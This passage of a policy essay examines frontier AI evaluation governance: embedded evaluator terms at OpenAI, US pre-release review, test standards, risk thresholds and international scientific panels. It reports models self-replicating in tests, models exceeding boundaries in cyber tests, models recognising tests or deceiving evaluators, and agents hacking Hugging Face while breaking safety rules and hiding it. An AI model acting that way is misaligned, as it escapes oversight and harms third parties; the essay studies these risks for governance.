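
OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. People who will see unreleased models need some vetting, but a company could also use it to exclude a critic. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would make that harder. Transluce isn't taking any payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks they look a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

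**Time.** Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits. Findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about governance, because the model and the methods of attacking it keep changing. It would therefore make sense to review the board's procedures once a year and test models whenever they change significantly. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding specify the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A 60- to 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would be long enough for Transluce's review but not for Apollo's.

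**Publication.** OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new terms for Transluce and Apollo are better. Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

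Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so the public won't know if it finds a serious fault in one. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A better rule would let Transluce publish results about internal models after a fixed period, or would also send them to a government agency.

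Assessors work on site using devices provided by OpenAI, which makes it harder for secrets to leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, or having an AI system analyse it and report only the result. Access carries other risks too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so evaluators need to contain the models as well as protect confidential information.

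### Why access isn't evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure evaluations produce useful results now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction in the title matters because if a team spends six weeks in a company's offices and reports no serious problems, that report is informative only if the team would probably have found a problem that was there.

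Evaluators can measure, to some extent, how well they detect bad behaviour in a company's logs. The company, or another evaluator, could plant examples in the logs without telling the team where they are. Readers would have good reason to take a report of no misbehaviour seriously if the team found 18 of 20 planted examples, but not if it found only 4. The planted examples would have to resemble real misbehaviour, which is difficult when nobody knows what that looks like.

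It also helps to start an evaluation with the claim it will test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, and OpenAI likewise thinks that evaluation reports should state which claim a test was designed to support. Readers can then judge whether the evaluator had the right access to test that claim. For example, if a company says that training never rewarded subversion, an evaluator can't determine whether that's true just by querying the finished model.

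The drawback is that a company might make claims only about things it has already checked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots, as well as validation of claims, among the purposes of outside assessments. A company's claims by definition leave out its blind spots, so evaluators need some freedom to follow up on what they notice. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust their scope as issues emerge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than people.

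Outside evaluation can produce information that policymakers use, even under imperfect terms. A METR report in November examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which outsiders could hardly have assessed by querying a released model. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

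### Pre-release access in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework for testing frontier models. Developers would give the US government access for up to 30 days before release. The benchmarks are classified, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers.

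Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In practice, the government has put a lot of pressure on companies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process in the order's first eight weeks, with no published criteria or defined timelines. During that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before making it more widely available. Seeing this happen to rivals gives a company a strong reason to volunteer.

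The framework was due in early August, but the White House said it would keep the document secret. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore don't know what makes a model subject to review, when the 30 days start, what happens when they end, or how a company can challenge a decision. They also don't know how deep the government's access goes, so they can't tell which claims the review could support.

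De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should be secret. But the government can publish the rules for a review while keeping the tests secret. For decades, the American government published the key lengths that brought encryption products under export controls, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Under a similar approach for AI, the government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and a company could release its model when the time allowed for review ran out unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Companies could design models to stay just below a published threshold, so De Mooy suggests treating any threshold as a first screen, combining it with tests for dangerous capabilities and updating it as the technology changes.

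The 30-day limit has another weakness, which publication wouldn't solve. The review could prevent a dangerous release, but it would come too late to affect what the model had already done inside the company.

### One government's gap

Suppose the NSA's group finds that a new model can break into a type of control system that many power stations use. American officials can warn US operators and ask the developer to delay the release or add safeguards. The roughly 100 organisations the government has approved for early access may be able to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The information gap between the company and the US government has narrowed, and people may be safer as a result.

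A power company in Britain learns about the danger only if American officials or the developer decide to warn it. Academic researchers can't check the finding, and the public may not know that a review took place. When the model comes out, its developer can say that it completed a government security review, but customers can't tell what the government tested or whether the model did well.

Some changes in 2026 probably left these other groups worse off. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian agency that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. Allies and the public had been able to read those assessments. Britain's institute also lost early access to at least one new model in September, after the White House's request. Information may not flow well even within Washington.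 *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

Detailed cyber results need to be kept from attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly statistics on all three, report to Congress and promptly announce any review that leads to restrictions. Allied governments need more than statistics because they have their own infrastructure to defend. An agreement to share serious findings within a fixed number of days, with institutes that can keep them secure, would give those governments a warning without publishing anything an attacker could use.

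## Setting shared standards for tests and reports

Sharing a test result with an ally or the public helps only if they can tell what it means. Evaluators differ in how they define the same risk, how they set up their tests and which results they consider dangerous. Two Chinese research groups tested the same two models for the same ability and got similar results, but one group announced that both models had crossed a red line and the other announced that no model had.

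### Two tests of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself without human help. Researchers worry about this because switching off one machine doesn't stop a system that has copies running on others.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) describes tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at Fudan University. The researchers let each model control a computer and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for more capable models. The Fudan team prompted its models to plan further ahead, and its follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that earlier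 evaluations tested parts of the task rather than the whole.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested models for self-replication without asking them to copy themselves. It put each model in charge of an online service, overloaded the service and told the model to restore it. The model also had a manual for the software that ran the service. An engineer would normally fix this problem by running more copies, so a model that "self-replicated" was often just doing the task it had been given.

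| | Fudan | Shanghai AI Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Copy yourself | Restore an overloaded service |
| Successful copying | A separate, working copy is running at the end | At least one new copy of the agent is running |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 trials | 7 of 10 trials |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |
| Red line | Copying itself without human help | Unauthorised copying that causes widespread, critical disruption |
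| Verdict | Both models crossed it | No model crossed it, but Qwen reached the warning zone |

With only ten trials per model, the differences in success rates could easily be due to chance. Fudan and Shanghai reached different verdicts because they defined their red lines differently. Fudan's line was low enough for a model to cross it by obeying a direct order, which shows ability but not inclination. Shanghai's line was so high that, as the lab acknowledges, tests in a closed environment can't show whether a model has crossed it. Its finding that no model had done so therefore couldn't have come from this experiment.

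The lab's warning zone depends on a formula:

safety score = 1 − R × (E + C) ÷ 2

R is the share of trials in which the model copied itself, E is the share in which it made more copies than the task needed, and C is the total number of copies, scaled to between 0 and 1. A score below 0.4 triggers a warning. A model that copied itself in every trial but never made too many copies would never trigger the warning, because it couldn't score below 0.5. Qwen triggered the warning by making too many copies in every trial, 66 in all. The formula measures excess reasonably well, but a reader who saw only the label "self-replication" would probably expect it to measure copying.

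Small changes to the instructions could also have large effects. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 9 of 10 trials, but in only 2 when the lab testing it told it not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. The same instruction barely affected a version of Qwen3, which went from 10 trials to 9. The results in the lab's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), can't be compared directly with those of 2025 because they come from a new scenario in which an outside process keeps shutting down the agent's copies.

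A standard for this test would have had to settle several questions:

- Does a copy need its own weights? Shanghai AI Lab ran some models through their developers' servers, so those models could "replicate" without copying any weights.
- What does the evaluator tell the model, and which tools and permissions does the model get?
- How many trials does the evaluator run, and how does the report express uncertainty?
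- Which result counts as crossing the line, and can the test produce that result?

Both groups published their methods in detail, so an expert can work out why they disagree by reading both papers, but an official who reads only the summaries can't. Companies often publish much less about their own tests.

### Terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It defines general concepts such as machine learning, but doesn't specify what an evaluator should count as self-replication. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it is evidence that a company has certain procedures, but it doesn't show that a model has passed a particular test.

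The UN's advisory body on AI proposed an AI standards exchange in 2024. Standards bodies, companies, civil society and scientists would maintain a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate their quality and identify gaps. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency working with ISO and IEC, has since opened a database of AI standards that provides part of this register. The database can help people notice when two standards define a word differently, but somebody still has to choose between the definitions.

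Governments can also make a term less useful. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as everything "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello points out that "Super Intelligence" then can't mark a level of ability at which systems need closer checks.

### Test methods

Work on test methods is further along, at least for simple tests. CAISI's parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted guidance on automated evaluations. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an alliance of government AI institutes, built on that guidance in *Best Practice* (2026). The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

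The network recommends that evaluators write down a test's purpose and exactly what it should measure before they start. They should score every model's answers in the same way. Evaluators who want to compare models under identical conditions should give them identical prompts, but those who want to know the most a model can do should find the prompts that suit it best. The network asks evaluators to record each change they make and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

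This guidance wouldn't have settled the self-replication dispute. It covers existing tests made up of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, usually graded automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI, the British member, says the network will give particular attention to agents next. Agent tests will be harder to standardise because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, an ambiguous task or a poor harness can make a capable agent fail.

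The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards for the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. They missed a 2025 deadline. The EU has since amended the act, which will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of standards for now. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but very different tests could meet that requirement.

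The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how its member companies assess and reduce risks. The reports help companies learn from each other, but members don't have to adopt a common test.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) proposes ways to make evaluations a better guide to real use. The OECD published the roadmap on its blog, but it is Tiedrich's own proposal rather than OECD policy. According to Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy with which Tiedrich is affiliated, the steps include balancing standardisation with customisation, testing throughout an application's life cycle, and tailoring evaluations to the different organisations that build and use AI. For example, a frontier company might run a standard cyber test on its model, while a hospital uses its own kinds of patient records to test a product built on that model. Tiedrich thinks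 better evaluation could also cut costs and widen competition.

The hard part is deciding how much to standardise. Giving every company the same test makes results easy to compare, but the test may not reflect how anyone actually uses the models. A good start for frontier models would be a small set of common tests that companies could add to. Companies should run these tests on their internal models too.

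### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the point at which a company promises to take stronger precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) shows that the EU's code of practice asks signatories for "clear and measurable thresholds", but the code lets each company define its own risk tiers.

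Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Company and date of framework | Threshold, in simplified form | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, after an earlier version had postponed the decision | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Harm |
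| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Ability |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Creates working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |

The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even if both companies tested it honestly. If each company said its own model was below its critical level, a customer would learn almost nothing about which model was safer.

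Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic originally set its threshold for weapons made from chemicals or pathogens at the point where a model could "significantly help" particular kinds of people to make and use them. Bello reports that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company rewrote the threshold in May. CeSIA, a French nonprofit that works on AI safety, concluded that a safety threshold isn't a minimum standard if each lab can change it on its own.

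Anthropic's explanation may well be right. The original wording was vague, and companies should be able to correct a badly drafted threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company that benefits also makes the decision. A rule could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require an outside body's approval to loosen one. The company would also have to publish how its current models score under the old and new thresholds.

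There is some evidence of a wider retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies have weakened key commitments. Competition makes weakening them easier to justify, because some companies judge their models' risk relative to what rivals have released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that these companies may misjudge a rival's model and wrongly conclude they can relax their own precautions without increasing overall risk.

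Anterola and colleagues, one of whom works at CeSIA, propose a common minimum standard that companies could exceed. The test for cyberattacks would be a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Everyone would use the same test software and let the model process up to 100 million tokens. In the results they collected, no model released up to February 2026 completed the attack. Two released that April did, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6.

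Evaluators would have to fix the number of trials in advance. A model that succeeds at a task a fifth of the time has an 11% chance of failing every trial if the company runs ten, but a 51% chance if the company runs only three. The token limit matters too, because performance keeps improving as the limit rises. A fixed limit makes companies' results comparable but doesn't show what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

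The proposal's statistical test is meant to rule out a single lucky run, but it doesn't. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the method specified, one success is always enough. Raising the threshold to 1% would require at least two successes in ten trials, but somebody would then have to defend the choice of 1%, which is the kind of argument the proposal is meant to avoid.

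Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to justify any numerical threshold for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching for a break in the trend of AI progress, which fits the language all three companies already use. No law yet enforces a shared minimum. SB 53 holds companies only to their own frameworks, so a company would be legally safer with no cyber threshold than with a strict one.

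In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. These examples, most of which came after the survey ran in 2024, support that view.

### Report formats

The main international reporting format comes from the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for companies to report how they follow the code. Companies answer a common set of questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

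The framework is partly meant to make companies' precautions comparable. Common questions help a reader find the relevant passage in each report, but companies answer in their own words and choose how much detail to give. Two companies can truthfully write that they test for cyber risks even if one ran 500 trials with expert help and the other ran five.

A more useful form would collect facts about each test: the model version, the instructions and tools the model had, the number of trials, the computing budget, the result with its margin of error, and the threshold that applied. Filling it in would take fairly little extra work, because evaluators need to record most of these facts anyway. Sensitive details could go only to a regulator.

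Companies also make judgements that such a form would miss. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce rules using company definitions that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, including what a company means by "safe", what it considers a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Companies could still make their own choices, but readers would see where they differed. If the two self-replication studies had included such a form, the conflict between their red lines would have been obvious.

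The EU's summaries of training data show that companies can fill in every box on a form without telling readers what they need to know. A regulator should therefore give a completed example for each question and reject answers that are less informative than the example.

### Standardising early or late

Standards set too early can lock in poor methods. A cyber standard written in 2024 might have required Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that was then difficult. The best models now solve about 93% of it, so it can hardly distinguish between them. Under that standard, companies would still have to run the test, and a regulator might mistake their high scores, or small differences between them, for useful evidence.

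Waiting to set standards may also leave some results permanently incomparable, because nobody can rerun a test on a closed model that its developer has retired. Policymakers would then lose the record of how risks changed over time. Formal standards are also slow to develop. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average and that the European Commission wants to cut this to four. By contrast, leading models went from never completing the simulated network attack to completing it in most trials in about two months.

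*AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the European think tank CFG, argues for interim thresholds that experts agree on early and refine later, as in radiology and food safety, an approach that works only if someone does refine them. A statement published with the safety chapter of the EU's code, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the chapter as a possible starting point for global standards and includes a request that the Commission provide a way to update it regularly.

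Standards should probably cover slow-changing things first. Evaluators will need to report the number of trials and the instructions whichever test they use, so reporting rules can be set now. The tests themselves belong in a separate list that a technical body can revise within weeks. When it replaces a test, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while so that readers can compare the two sets of results. Interim thresholds should have expiry dates to force a review even when everyone is busy.

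### Who writes the standards

It makes sense for companies to help set the standards, because their staff know the most about frontier models and a standard written without them could easily require something impossible or pointless. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight. The companies argue that industry practices can evolve quickly and that shared ones would prevent a "race to the bottom".

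Companies that help set standards may choose tests they expect to pass. Standards work also takes a lot of unpaid time, which a large company can spare more easily than a charity or a university. Outsiders may not know who is writing the standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more transparency around the bodies that develop its AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). These bodies could easily improve transparency by publishing their drafts, the objections raised and their members' employers.

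Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an American standards body that frontier companies would fund. Companies could volunteer models for it to test up to 30 days before release. The plan follows the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Taylor objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company.

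Hassabis's plan would be much stronger if AI companies had to join the testing body and a government agency supervised it. A body that tests only volunteered models can't do much about a company that stays away. Industry funding isn't necessarily the main problem, since brokers also pay for FINRA, which they generally have to join and which a government agency supervises.

Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of standard evaluations alongside the government's classified ones, and wants its engineers to work with the companies' teams. Taylor rejects the objection that published tests show people how to evade them, arguing that this question was settled long ago in cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison works for methods but not for test questions, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure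 after everyone has read it, while published questions can end up in training data. CAISI could publish its methods, scoring rules and sample questions, and keep the rest private.

Companies also have to use a public standard for it to work, and Taylor suggests starting with government purchasing. Since 1995 NIST has run a programme that checks cryptographic products against a federal standard, and Taylor credits the programme with building the market for trustworthy cryptographic products. Federal agencies could likewise require AI suppliers to show which standard tests they had run, how they ran them and how uncertain the results were. That would give companies a commercial reason to produce comparable results, though it would have little effect on models they didn't plan to sell.

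## Running an independent scientific panel

Even when evaluators follow the same standards, their results are scattered across company documents, academic papers and government reports, and some conflict. A scientific panel is a group of experts who review this evidence for governments, judge how reliable it is, and report where researchers agree, where they disagree and what is still unknown. Governments can then debate policy without first having to settle the facts, and countries with no AI specialists get the same account as countries with thousands.

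Three panels of this kind now cover frontier AI: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the team that writes the International AI Safety Report, and a panel that advises the EU on enforcing its AI Act. None of them makes rules, so their influence depends on whether people believe them. That depends heavily on who appoints the members, what ties the members may have to companies, and who can change the text before it comes out.

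### From climate science to AI

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment bodies set up in 1988. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that scientists assess the evidence and write the reports for both the IPCC and a similar body for biodiversity. Governments help decide which questions to study, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers.

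A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But governments can use the approval stage to weaken findings they dislike, and the process is slow. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. At that pace, a panel on AI that started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would finish its first cycle in late 2028 at the earliest.

The UN's AI panel began with the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Minkara (2026) writes that the group spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. In its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI policy. Governments accepted both ideas that month in an agreement called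 the Global Digital Compact, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

UN member states took another eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", may add shorter briefs, and can't cover military AI.

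The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. When Guterres sent his list to the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted for the list and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

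The panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, it published a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN had expected a first annual report that month, but the panel's announcement instead promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The next global dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

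### What the preliminary report found

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers topics from farming to child safety. Its most relevant finding here is that companies know more than officials about whether models are safe, because companies design most of the safety tests and largely choose which results officials see. The panel lists this first among six reasons why the world struggles to measure AI's abilities. The others include models that memorise test answers, recognise when they are being tested or deceive their evaluators.

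Better science alone won't solve these problems. The panel points out that outsiders can check tools for reading a closed model's internal activity only if the developer gives them deeper access.

The UN panel's finding on asymmetry is well supported but not new. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, which came out five months earlier. Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and, according to the European Commission, also sits on the EU's panel. Two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the earlier report. Because of this overlap, agreement among these bodies isn't independent confirmation.

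The finding is still worth repeating, because a report from a body that the General Assembly appointed has a better chance of reaching countries that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel cites a UN estimate that there are 118 such countries, mostly in the global South.

In the report, the panel also acknowledges that it can't yet tell whether AI's productivity gains will add up across a whole economy, or how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. It calls the evidence on whether existing governance instruments work "thin", so a government can't use the report to decide which disclosure rule to copy.

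### Three designs

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | More than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, and a chair leads a separate writing team | The European Commission appoints up to 60 after an open call |
| Company ties | Members must disclose their interests but may work for AI companies | Companies review a draft, and the writers decide what to change | Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence |
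| Dissent | The report expresses a "broad consensus", and members needn't endorse every point | The chair has final responsibility, and the text needn't match any contributor's views | The panel decides by majority, with no duty to record minority views |
| How often it reports | Yearly, with briefs in between | January 2025 and February 2026 so far | When the AI Office asks or the panel chooses |
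| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes, through the AI Office, which can refuse |
| Can it issue a formal alert? | No, though it can publish a brief | No | Yes, by majority vote |

The three designs handle company ties very differently. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and notes that critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. These members know how companies build AI, and they are a small minority. But in July, Tucker and Dignum, with three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden, found that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They stress that this isn't evidence that companies control the panel. They want it to publish full declarations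 and set up a committee that can make members step aside from topics where they have a conflict. Dignum supported creating the panel and served on the advisory body that proposed it.

The EU was stricter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars anyone who works for an AI provider and requires the Commission to publish every member's declaration of interests. Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can therefore give advice without voting on scientific findings.

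Even the EU's rule allows some indirect ties, because it covers an expert's own contracts but not their employer's. At least one panel member has worked at Apollo Research, which now assesses models inside OpenAI. The panel would be much weaker without people who have first-hand experience of frontier models, so publishing such ties is probably better than banning them.

The International AI Safety Report lists no writers from frontier AI companies, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own systems that nobody else would notice, but they can also argue against findings they dislike, with better information than the writers have. The IPCC deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, and an AI panel could do the same.

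### Evidence that comes from the companies

Under Resolution 79/325, the UN panel is to synthesise "existing research" and has no power to request anything from a company. The International AI Safety Report is also based mainly on what others have published. If a company withholds a test result, neither can include it, however independent its experts are.

The preliminary report shows this effect in a passage stating that leading developers have begun to hold back models that cross the developers' own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside verifies those thresholds. All six of its sources are documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company's policy is good evidence of what it has promised, but can't show that it kept the promise. Tucker and colleagues make the same complaint about the report's claims on AI capabilities. They argue that a panel can't call companies' self-assessment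 a weakness and then rely on it without explaining how the panel corrects for that weakness.

The panel often has no better source than the companies themselves, so leaving out their evidence would make the report less informative. It would be more useful to label each important claim by its source: a company alone, an outside evaluator with access, or several groups that independently got the same result. Readers could then see how much of the report depends on companies' word.

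Wording can also hide who holds the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" but leaves out the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio thinks this attempt at neutrality will carry over into policies based on the report. The title overstates the problem, because the report also says design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, and that private firms make many of the decisions about data, safeguards and release. But Salvaggio is right that lawmakers tend to copy definitions into laws, where the surrounding explanation is easily lost. An official who reads that "AI agents violated instructions" also needs to know which company ran the agents and has the logs.

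The UN calls the panel an "early-warning system". With its present powers, it can warn governments early about what public evidence means, but not about a problem only a company has seen, such as the Medicare breach before OpenAI told Australia about it.

### Keeping up with the technology

A panel's findings also go out of date. The preliminary report gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. A minister who relied on the UN's figure four months after it came out would have badly underestimated the best models.

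The two scores aren't fully comparable, though. Anthropic's model could use tools, which usually means searching the web and running code on this kind of test. The UN panel took its score from a public leaderboard run by Scale AI, one of the makers of the exam, and doesn't specify whether the models on it had tools. A model with web access can look up obscure facts that another model would have to remember, and might find discussions of the questions. The scores also come from different testers. A leaderboard tests many companies' models the same way, while a developer can choose the setup that suits its own model. Some of the 29-point difference therefore reflects the conditions, and finding out how much would require testing both models under the same ones.

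The lag would be a problem even without Anthropic's result. By the panel's own figures, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or about 2.3 points a month. At that rate, it would rise another 28 points between annual reports.

Some findings stay current for longer. In a year, companies will probably still know much more than outsiders about how their models' safety was tested, and computing power will probably still be concentrated in two countries. Annual reports suit findings like these. Test scores belong in an online table that the panel updates every month or so, with the date of each test, who ran it and whether the model could use tools.

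The panel can publish thematic briefs on sudden events. It released its first on 21 September, within three months of the event it covered, a hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it. According to the panel, all three were present in the hack. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel is more worried about training, because today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing.

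The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty about one as reassuring. This is a sensible way to write about a single alarming case, and the brief reached governments far sooner than an annual report could have.

Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders. The claim about agents' goals also depends partly on OpenAI's training records and logs, which the panel has no right to see. A brief like this should have an expiry date or a promised revision, so that a hurried judgement doesn't become the permanent account. The panel has at least shown that it can produce briefs regularly. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI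 Capacity-Building* lists another on 20 November.

### The American objection

Before the vote in February, the US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also reports that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

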